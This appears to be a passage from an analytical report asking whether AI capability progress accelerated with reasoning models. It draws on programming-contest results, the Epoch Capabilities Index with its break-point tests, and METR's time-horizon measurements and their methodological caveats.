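| 2025 | OpenAI's general models | 50 | 533 | 438 |
| 2026 | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, adapted | As for people | 535 | 361 |

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 contest under the same rules as human contestants, with ten hours and 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, grouped and ranked them in much the same way as AlphaCode 2, and submitted the most promising. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 submissions for each problem at random would have earned 156 points on average, so the selection strategy added 57.

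When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi scored 362 points without any selection among its programs. It had therefore written the programs needed for a gold medal but was weak at recognising them. The 362 points are evidence of what the model could sometimes produce, but they don't amount to a gold-medal performance because no human contestant gets 10,000 tries.

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems under the normal submission limit. From 1,024 attempts at each problem, it submitted the 50 in which the model had reasoned longest, and scored 396. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program first and then check the fast program's outputs against it, which replaced part of what engineers had programmed by hand for o1-ioi. This version of o3 had also trained on more recent data than the version rated 2724, although OpenAI reports that the data ended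 before the contest.

In 2025, an OpenAI system competed in the IOI's online track for AI and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that the system had the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. This time OpenAI combined several general-purpose models instead of training a special one. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025* lists the system's score as 533.29, against 591.23 for the human winner.

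Single models that the public could use did less well. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compared their scores with the medal thresholds of past contests and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have earned bronze in five contest years and silver in one. The problems were already public, so these results may somewhat overstate the models' ability.

A version of Nvidia's Nemotron model adapted for the 2026 informatics Olympiad outscored every human contestant. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that it scored 535.4 under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students. The top human score was 498.27, which People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms.

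The winning AI scores in 2025 and 2026 are almost identical, but the gold threshold fell by 77 points, which suggests that the 2026 contest was harder. The similar scores therefore don't mean that progress stopped. OpenAI's system finished 95 points above the threshold in 2025, and Nvidia's finished 174 points above it in 2026.

Much of the score still comes from methods applied after training. A small Nemotron model scored 130 points on the 2025 problems before Ginsburg trained it for contests and 291 afterwards. A procedure that repeatedly writes, tests and revises programs then added 177 points, slightly more than the training had, which brought the score to 468, above the gold threshold.

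These results can't be converted into years of progress, because the series has no result from before reasoning models. A medal can also be weak evidence of a model's ability, since o1-ioi's result in the 2024 contest was either average or good enough for gold, depending on the submission limit.

### The ICPC finals and the end of human opponents

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams. A solution counts only if it passes every test, and teams that solve the same number of problems are ranked by the time they took. At the World Finals in September 2025, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems.

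OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. The system got 11 right on the first submission and the hardest one on the ninth, according to the company's statement, which Willison quotes. GPT-5 produced correct answers to 11 problems, but an experimental model chose which answers to submit and solved the remaining problem. The result therefore doesn't show what GPT-5 would have scored alone. VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* reports that OpenAI took part in the on-site track for AI, where the contest's judging system marked its submissions alongside those of the human teams.

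Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved ten problems, which would have placed it second. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that it competed remotely and started ten minutes after the teams. Several copies of the model proposed solutions, ran them and used one another's attempts to improve them. Within half an hour, the system solved a problem that no human team solved, which involved filling reservoirs through a network of ducts. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were correct but did not check the system that produced them.

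By 2026, an AI system could outscore the world's best contestants by a wide margin. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites 12 of them to the algorithm division of its yearly finals. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, entered a system that solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best person scored 4,300. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter this division a year earlier.

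The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system had no internet access and consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small scaffold that let it use more computation. One of the two hardest problems took it about three hours. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the company's systems could not have solved most of the five problems six months earlier.

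If no person finishes ahead of a system, the contest can establish only a minimum for its rating. Measuring further progress on this scale would require much harder problems or other AI systems as opponents.

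## Statistical tests for a break across many benchmarks

Most benchmarks cover only part of the period. Models had nearly saturated MATH by the time o1 appeared, and FrontierMath has no usable scores from before o1. Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers models from before and after o1. Epoch has analyzed the index three times, each time finding that progress became about twice as fast during 2024. In the latest analysis, o1 was about 1.3 years ahead of models that did not reason at length. It is less clear from these analyses when the change happened, whether it began with a jump, and whether it extends beyond mathematics and programming.

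### How the index joins different tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and σ is the logistic function. Capability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

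A model with a given capability can score very differently on different benchmarks. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning, an index score of 142. The model got 78% on the OTIS practice exams and 19% on FrontierMath, which is one reason the method assigns FrontierMath a much higher difficulty.

The slope describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong essay, explains why slopes differ. If all the questions on a test are about equally hard, small differences between models change the score a lot, but only over a narrow range of ability. A test that mixes easy and hard questions covers a wider range less precisely.

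Models that took both an old and a new test link the two. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1, and model A scored 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one. These scores are 2.2 and −1.4 in logits, so the new test is 3.6 units harder. Model B took only the new test and scored 60%, or 0.4 logits, which makes it 1.8 units more capable than A. The formula predicts that B would score about 98% on the old test.

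One unusual score from model A would distort this comparison, so the method fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the available scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The fit does not use release dates, so it assumes no trend over time.

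The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the public version fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals about 24 of these points. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and each new result can slightly change every model's score.

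### A trial with simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues checked whether their method could detect an acceleration in progress. They simulated models whose capability grew steadily until a chosen date and then faster, while new benchmarks became harder at a constant rate. Each simulated model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the best models, and reported an acceleration if the slope rose by more than a set factor.

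With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and this false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an acceleration was 50% likely beforehand, a positive result would raise its probability to only 1 / (1 + 0.38), or 72%, even if the method never missed a real one. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, not to prove them.

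On real scores, the trend steepened in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. Including the sparser data from before 2023 lowered the factor to about 1.7. The threshold is arbitrary, so the near miss matters less than the test's false-alarm rate, and a break found this way needs support from other evidence.

### A single bend in April 2024

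Epoch AI's first analysis of the public index used a similar method on data from December 2021 to December 2025. Its frontier series has 17 points. Epoch AI fitted two straight segments that had to meet at the bend,

y = a + bt + s · max(0, t − T),

and tried 5,000 possible dates for T. The best was 8 April 2024, with progress of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

Epoch AI compared a line with a bend against a single straight line using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Lower values are better, and the bend lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Across 2,000 random resamples of the data, the line with a bend scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. This is fairly good evidence against a constant rate of progress. However, the 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the rate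 may have risen by only about 30% or may have roughly tripled.

The 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends before o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024. This does not necessarily mean that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived, because the fitted line cannot represent a level jump. The line follows the break formula given at the beginning of this report, with J set to zero. If scores really do jump, the best continuous line steepens before the jump to reach the higher scores.

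Epoch AI's later data show how large this effect could be. Its line for reasoning models begins on 12 September 2024, 4.7 points above the line for other models, and rises 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines meet 0.6 years earlier (4.7 / 7.8), in February 2024. A jump and a faster rate that both began in September could therefore appear as a bend in early 2024, even if nothing changed then.

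An apparent dating error may also have moved the bend. The first analysis gives Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.3 points and dates it to 24 May 2024. Epoch AI's data from September 2026 list two versions of this model, with 127.2 points for the May 2024 version and 132.7 for the September 2024 version. The first analysis seems to have dated the later version's score four months too early, which makes progress before o1-preview look faster than it was.

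The slope before the bend is also uncertain. Four of the 17 points date from before April 2022, a period with few benchmark results, and the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122. Epoch AI cautions about these early scores but reports that leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions. It also acknowledges that it did not compare the bend with a smoothly accelerating curve.

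### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 report made that comparison using four measures of progress: the ECI, an index for mathematics, an index for the programming test WeirdML V2, and the time horizon, which the research organisation METR bases on how long tasks take people.

The mathematics index uses almost the same formula as the ECI but applies it to individual questions instead of average scores. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight the ECI gives its questions, without adding evidence. Using individual questions avoids this problem.

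In WeirdML V2, models write machine-learning programs, and their scores depend on how accurately the programs classify data. A model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

- a single straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models
- a line with at most one break, at a date the data determine
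- five smoothly accelerating curves, ranging from a very slight speed-up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date

It fitted each curve to the earliest data, predicted later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. This is a stricter test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can follow random variation in past scores and still predict badly.

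Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the mathematics index and the time horizon. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The general conclusions were the same under four ways of preparing the data. One of these fills the gaps between releases with intermediate values, so that a burst of releases does not look like faster progress.

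But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the analysis gives strong evidence that progress sped up and weaker evidence that it changed abruptly when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI also chose its eight curves in 2026, when it already knew how well reasoning models had done. A forecaster in June 2024, when the ECI predictions begin, would have had no reason to draw a second line for reasoning models, because they did not yet exist.

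The agreement between measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share some data. MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the OTIS exams count toward both the ECI and the mathematics index. If reasoning models are unusually good at these tests, both measures will rise faster.

On WeirdML V2, the single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at the restricted conditions WeirdML tests. It also notes that the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real break. The result therefore gives some reason to doubt that progress sped up in every skill, but it is only weak evidence that progress on WeirdML did not speed up.

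### How far the two lines have separated

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the separate lines for the ECI, using 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning ones. It found that reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The reasoning models' scores stayed close to a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, so their rate of improvement seems to have been steady after the initial break.

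The non-reasoning line gives an earlier rate for converting scores into years. Its values rise by 6.4 points a year before rounding. When OpenAI made o1 available to developers on 17 December 2024, the model's score was 142.7 and the line stood at 134.3, so its lead was

D = (142.7 − 134.3) / 6.4 = 1.3 years.

The line gives the expected score on the same date, so there is no elapsed time to subtract. The next table applies the calculation to other models. Epoch AI's line ends in February 2025, so the expected scores in the last three rows come from extending it.

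| Model | Release | ECI | Non-reasoning line | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 0.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 1.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 136.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 2.9 |

The growing lead suggests a change in slope, not just a jump, assuming non-reasoning models would have kept improving at 6.4 points a year.

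Epoch AI also calculated a range that should contain the score of the next record-setting non-reasoning model 90% of the time. In mid-September 2024, this range was about 127 to 138 points. The first two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview (135.8 points), fell within it and so were compatible with the slower trend. By mid-December, the range was 129 to 139, and the full o1 was well above it, a clear departure from that trend.

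Five of the ten models on this baseline came out after o1-preview: the September version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and GPT-4.5. If their developers had already adopted some of the new training methods, or trained them on text written by reasoning models, the baseline is steeper than the trend before reasoning models and understates o1's lead.

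A line through only the five earlier models rises by 2.3 points a year, which puts o1 5.6 years ahead of the trend. This rate is low mainly because the record barely moved in the year after GPT-4. The record for non-reasoning models then rose much faster, by about 11 points, from 126.5 in February 2024 to 137.6 a year later. At that rate, o1's 7.5-point lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was released six days before o1, equals only about eight months of progress.

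The 11-point rise makes it hard to argue that reasoning models caused the entire speed-up. Non-reasoning models were also improving at nearly twice the average rate of their own trend line. Either progress had sped up for other reasons, or the methods behind reasoning models were already helping other models.

### A scale without natural units

Dividing by a yearly rate makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI accepts that an index score means nothing by itself, but argues that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere, so a steeper slope indicates faster progress.

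However, the equal spacing depends on the formula's assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, with only its position and steepness differing between benchmarks. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, rises from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% each count as one unit. If benchmarks can follow curves of any rising shape, their scores establish little more than which models are better. One could then compress the upper part of the scale until the 2024 bend disappeared, without contradicting the scores.

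Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two versions predicted left-out scores about equally well, so the data do not favour the S-curve over the straight line.

In the version of the fit that includes older models, the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, yet many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the later change may have been less noticeable because there were more notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that the older scores are unreliable. Equal gains on the index also may not correspond to equally impressive improvements.

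One comparison avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the models. o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and the first non-reasoning model to beat it was GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6 five and a half months later. Stretching the scale would not change that delay, which is close to the lead of 0.6 years in the table. The two models' 90% intervals overlap, so their order is not certain. No non-reasoning model had matched o1 by the release of GPT-4.5 ten weeks later, where the series ends, so this method gives only a minimum for o1's lead.

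### Benchmarks chosen in response to models

More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used came out in April 2024 or later, which is also when the bend appears. If designers responded to the models of the time with tests that favour long calculations and multi-step programming tasks, models trained for such work will gain faster on the index even if their other skills keep improving at the old rate. Estimating each test's difficulty corrects for harder tests but not for a change in the skills tested.

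Ho and colleagues checked whether the overall rate of progress depended on the choice of benchmarks by dropping random groups of them 100 times. The rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases, so it doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But the bend could still move or change size without changing the overall rate.

In a second check, Ho and colleagues tested for benchmark gaming by comparing nine benchmarks on which major developers had reported scores with ten on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, or less than three months of average progress, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence against heavy tuning to well-known tests. It doesn't resolve the concern about a change in skills, because every benchmark in the comparison dated from 2024 or later.

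Developers can also publish only their most flattering results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running some tests itself and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are good. It has also planned to let users choose their own benchmarks, so critics could see how much the index depends on which ones are included.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Growth in an average across such tests can speed up because of large gains in a few areas.

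Epoch AI similarly warns that the three measures that showed faster progress concentrate on programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check automatically. It would like to repeat the analysis in other fields, but few benchmarks there have scores from a wide enough range of models.

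## Human task time as a common scale

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Time is a more familiar unit than the points of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On METR's original tasks, o1 was about a month ahead of the long-run trend and o3 about five months ahead. On a revised set of tasks, o3's lead is more than a year. Task times have grown faster since 2024, but models that did not reason at length were already improving quickly that year.

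### How METR estimates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

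Skilled people attempt most of the tasks under timed conditions. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish in 30 and 120 minutes, the length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes. Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits the curve

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task and σ is the logistic function. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

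Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, roughly the average in METR's data. It should succeed on 65% of 30-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) describes the horizon as an amount of human labour, not the length of time a model can work by itself. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The people used for comparison know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is what a new contractor, rather than an employee who knows the code, could do in two hours. A 50% success rate also does not mean that a model has an even chance on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according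 to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### A scale without a maximum

Like a Codeforces rating, a horizon has no maximum. It can grow from minutes to weeks, and steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

The measure works only if human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for a model. It also requires tasks whose lengths are close to the model's horizon. If a model succeeds on nearly all the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them, so a set of tasks can become saturated even though the scale has no maximum.

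Comparing growth rates also requires assuming that each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by estimating the difficulty of METR's tasks from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose overall with the time humans needed, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

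The best models crossed this flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, just when growth seemed to speed up, but the flat stretch probably does not explain the speed-up. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and it fits its curve to a model's results on tasks of every length. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their own estimates of ability on a comparable scale, the points almost matched METR's horizons. The trend in ability therefore seems sound, even though a horizon of, say, 10 minutes is a poor guide to which tasks a model can do.

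### The trend and the size of the lead

Kwa and colleagues found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR published new estimates from an expanded set of 228 tasks. The table shows the doubling times from both sets.

| Period | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
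| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the pre-2023 models on the new tasks, so the top row of the last column uses their old estimates.

For a horizon, the conversion to years uses the number of doublings since the last earlier model. That model is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the last record before the January 2024 cutoff. The horizon of o1 was 39.2 minutes, against 8.6 for GPT-4, which is 2.2 doublings in 1.08 years. With one doubling every 196 days, or 0.54 years, its lead was

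D = 0.54 × log₂(39.2 / 8.6) − 1.08 = 0.1 years.

The next table repeats the calculation for later models.

| Model | Horizon in minutes, original tasks | Lead in years | Horizon in minutes, expanded tasks | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 39 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 0.2 | 60 | 0.9 |
| o3 | 94 | 0.4 | 121 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 0.4 | 214 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 0.7 | 320 | 1.4 |

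These leads are probably too small, because the 196-day rate comes from data that include reasoning models. The strict baseline doesn't give a usable estimate either, because the horizon on the expanded tasks rose only from 3.5 to 3.6 minutes between GPT-4's March and November 2023 versions. Extrapolating from that growth would put every later model decades ahead.

Most of the difference between the two sets of leads comes from GPT-4. Its November version scored 8.5 minutes on the original tasks but only 3.6 on the expanded ones, which alone adds eight months to every lead in the last column. Starting from the March version instead reduces o3's lead on the expanded tasks from 1.3 years to 0.7.

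### Too few long tasks

METR added 73 tasks to the set, removed 15 and changed 53 others. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the 89-day and 109-day figures measure slightly different things. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates.

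METR's data also included few somewhat shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. Solving a few more of them could noticeably raise a model's horizon.

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure that had made the curves too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction shortened recent horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it shortens the leads in the table by only about two months.

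Other choices, such as which tasks to include, matter more for the newest models. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the public tasks reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

A model's estimated time horizon can fall even when its results improve. If Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimate would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted success curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR found that most reasonable alternative methods also give shorter horizons for recent models, though usually within METR's wide confidence intervals.

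METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the expanded set nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The data can therefore show fast growth up to early 2026, but not whether the pace has changed since then.

### Did growth speed up before reasoning models?

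The horizons for 2024 come from METR's original tasks. Only the last model in the table reasons at length.

| Model | Release | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 29.0 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 minutes |

From GPT-4o to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which used long reasoning, the time horizon doubled every 98 days, almost as fast as the 89-day doubling time that commentators quote for the whole period since 2024. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did slightly better than o1-preview on HCAST, the largest source of METR's longer tasks, averaging 46% success against 44%, while o1 reached 54%.

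However, a series that starts with GPT-4o starts at the end of a slow period. From the November version of GPT-4 to October 2024, the horizon doubled every 200 days, almost exactly the long-run rate. The burst in mid-2024 could therefore have been the start of a faster trend or a return to the old one after a pause.

The measurements are too noisy to decide between these. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another LessWrong essay, notes that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though the models are 15 months apart. METR also spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adapting its scaffold to o1 and to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much less on other models. This may have favoured those two.

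Later growth is stronger evidence for a change in slope. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on the original tasks doubled every 123 days for almost a year. A pause followed by a catch-up cannot explain growth that lasted this long. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves also favoured separate lines for reasoning and other models on this measure. Kwa and colleagues, writing when there were fewer models, thought the faster growth since 2024 might be noise and recommended a formal test for a change in slope.

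They suggested that reinforcement learning might explain the faster growth, since developers had begun using it to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. This training could keep growth faster or give only a one-time boost. METR's records cannot separate its effect from that of training models to write out their reasoning. Separating the two would require horizons for later models with written reasoning removed, but the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the last record-setter that clearly did not reason at length.

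### Nine benchmarks converted into human time

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. The estimates put programming, mathematics and science tests on one scale, but the conversion is approximate. For some benchmarks, METR had data on individual tasks or difficulty levels and could fit both the horizon and the slope. For the others it had only an overall score, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score.

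Many of the human times were also estimates. For the OTIS practice exams, which the study calls Mock AIME, Thomas Kwa divided each exam's 180 minutes among its 15 problems, assuming that the longest took five times as long as the shortest. He then lengthened the times to reflect how often a strong student would fail each problem. For MATH, he timed himself on a sample of problems.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
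|---|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and programming | GPQA, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer's visual interface | OSWorld, WebArena | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Mock AIME had a doubling time of about three months, and METR's tasks had one of about four. GPQA, MATH and LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming problems, were also within the two-to-six-month range. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks over the same period.

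The SWE-bench figure probably overstates how fast horizons grew. It relies on contractors' guesses about how long each repair would take, and METR treated every repair labelled "under 15 minutes" as taking 3.9 minutes. When people attempted four of these, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the time easy tasks take makes the horizons of weaker models too short, so later growth looks steeper.

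On GPQA Diamond, the method fails near saturation. The best models do almost as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones, so the results do not show how long a question would have to take people for the models' success rate to fall to 50%. Video tests had a similar problem, and METR did not use them to estimate a trend.

Despite these problems, the study gives some evidence that growth was also fast outside METR's tasks. Computer use was about two years behind mathematics and programming but improving at a similar rate, while driving improved much more slowly. The study is less useful for dating a break in the trend, because most of the benchmarks have few results from before 2024. Benchmark makers may also choose subjects where they expect progress soon, which would bias the sample towards fast growth.

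### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a levelling-off fits METR's data at least as well as continued doubling. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models and found that growth had been fastest on 6 June 2025 and was already slowing. They presented this as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

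An S-curve grows fastest at half its maximum. METR's records around the date of fastest growth were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. The fitted curve passes close to these points, so its maximum must be roughly 200 minutes.

The data behind the curve ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November 2025 with a horizon of 173 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later and scored 289 minutes on the same tasks. Its confidence interval starts at 110 minutes, so this result alone does not rule out the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 719 minutes on the expanded tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on those tasks than on the original ones, and raising the curve's maximum by the same proportion gives about 310 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6's result was more than twice that, and even its horizon of 431 minutes on private tasks was well above it.

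The early midpoint arose largely because Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised squared error in minutes rather than in the logarithm of minutes. A curve that puts GPT-4's horizon at twice METR's 5.4 minutes has a squared error of 29 for that model, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% gives about 300. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and can be wrong by a large factor for earlier ones. With logarithms, a twofold error would have the same weight for every model.

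Measured in minutes, the apparent slowdown in growth in late 2025 depends on which model ends the comparison. The record rose by about 15 minutes a month from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, and by 10 a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the comparison ends instead with Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the second figure becomes 42.

The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve. This does not show that the S-curve is better, because METR had fitted its curve to logarithms and the S-curve has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. METR objects to S-curves more generally because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different maximums.

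Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, in which a horizon is the product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. In their fit, base ability grew fastest in November 2024, and the reasoning boost would grow fastest in June 2026. The product of several S-curves can look like a steady exponential as long as new methods keep arriving. Reasoning could therefore have made a large difference even if the trend continued unchanged, because progress might otherwise have slowed.

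The evidence for that slowdown is weak. Of the seven record-setting models in their data released after o1-preview, only the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly did not reason at length, so the later estimates of base ability depend mostly on the assumed formula. This second model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then level off. Extending the 173-minute record at one doubling every 196 days gives only about six hours by then, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February 2026. That result is evidence against the forecast but does not refute it, because it came from the expanded tasks, which tend to give recent models longer horizons.

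## Forecasts made before the results

Both Epoch AI and Ge et al. chose their curves after most of the scores were in. A forecast recorded before the results avoids this weakness. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than overestimated it, but their largest error on a test score came in June 2022, more than two years before o1-preview.

### Why a surprise need not be a break

Let y be the result, f the forecast and m the score that the earlier trend would have produced. The forecaster's error is then

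y − f = (y − m) + (m − f).

Only the first part, y − m, measures a break in the trend; the second measures how far the forecaster misjudged the trend. Suppose a test's best scores in three successive years were 5%, 10% and 20%. A forecaster who adds the latest gain predicts 30% for the fourth year. If the score doubles again to 40%, the forecast is 10 points too low even though the trend continued.

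A surprise is therefore weaker evidence of a break the more often forecasters guess too low in ordinary years. If they guess too low 75% of the time without a break and 95% of the time with one, a low guess raises the probability of a break from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75), or 56%. A break can also happen without surprising anyone, if forecasters expected a new method to work.

### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

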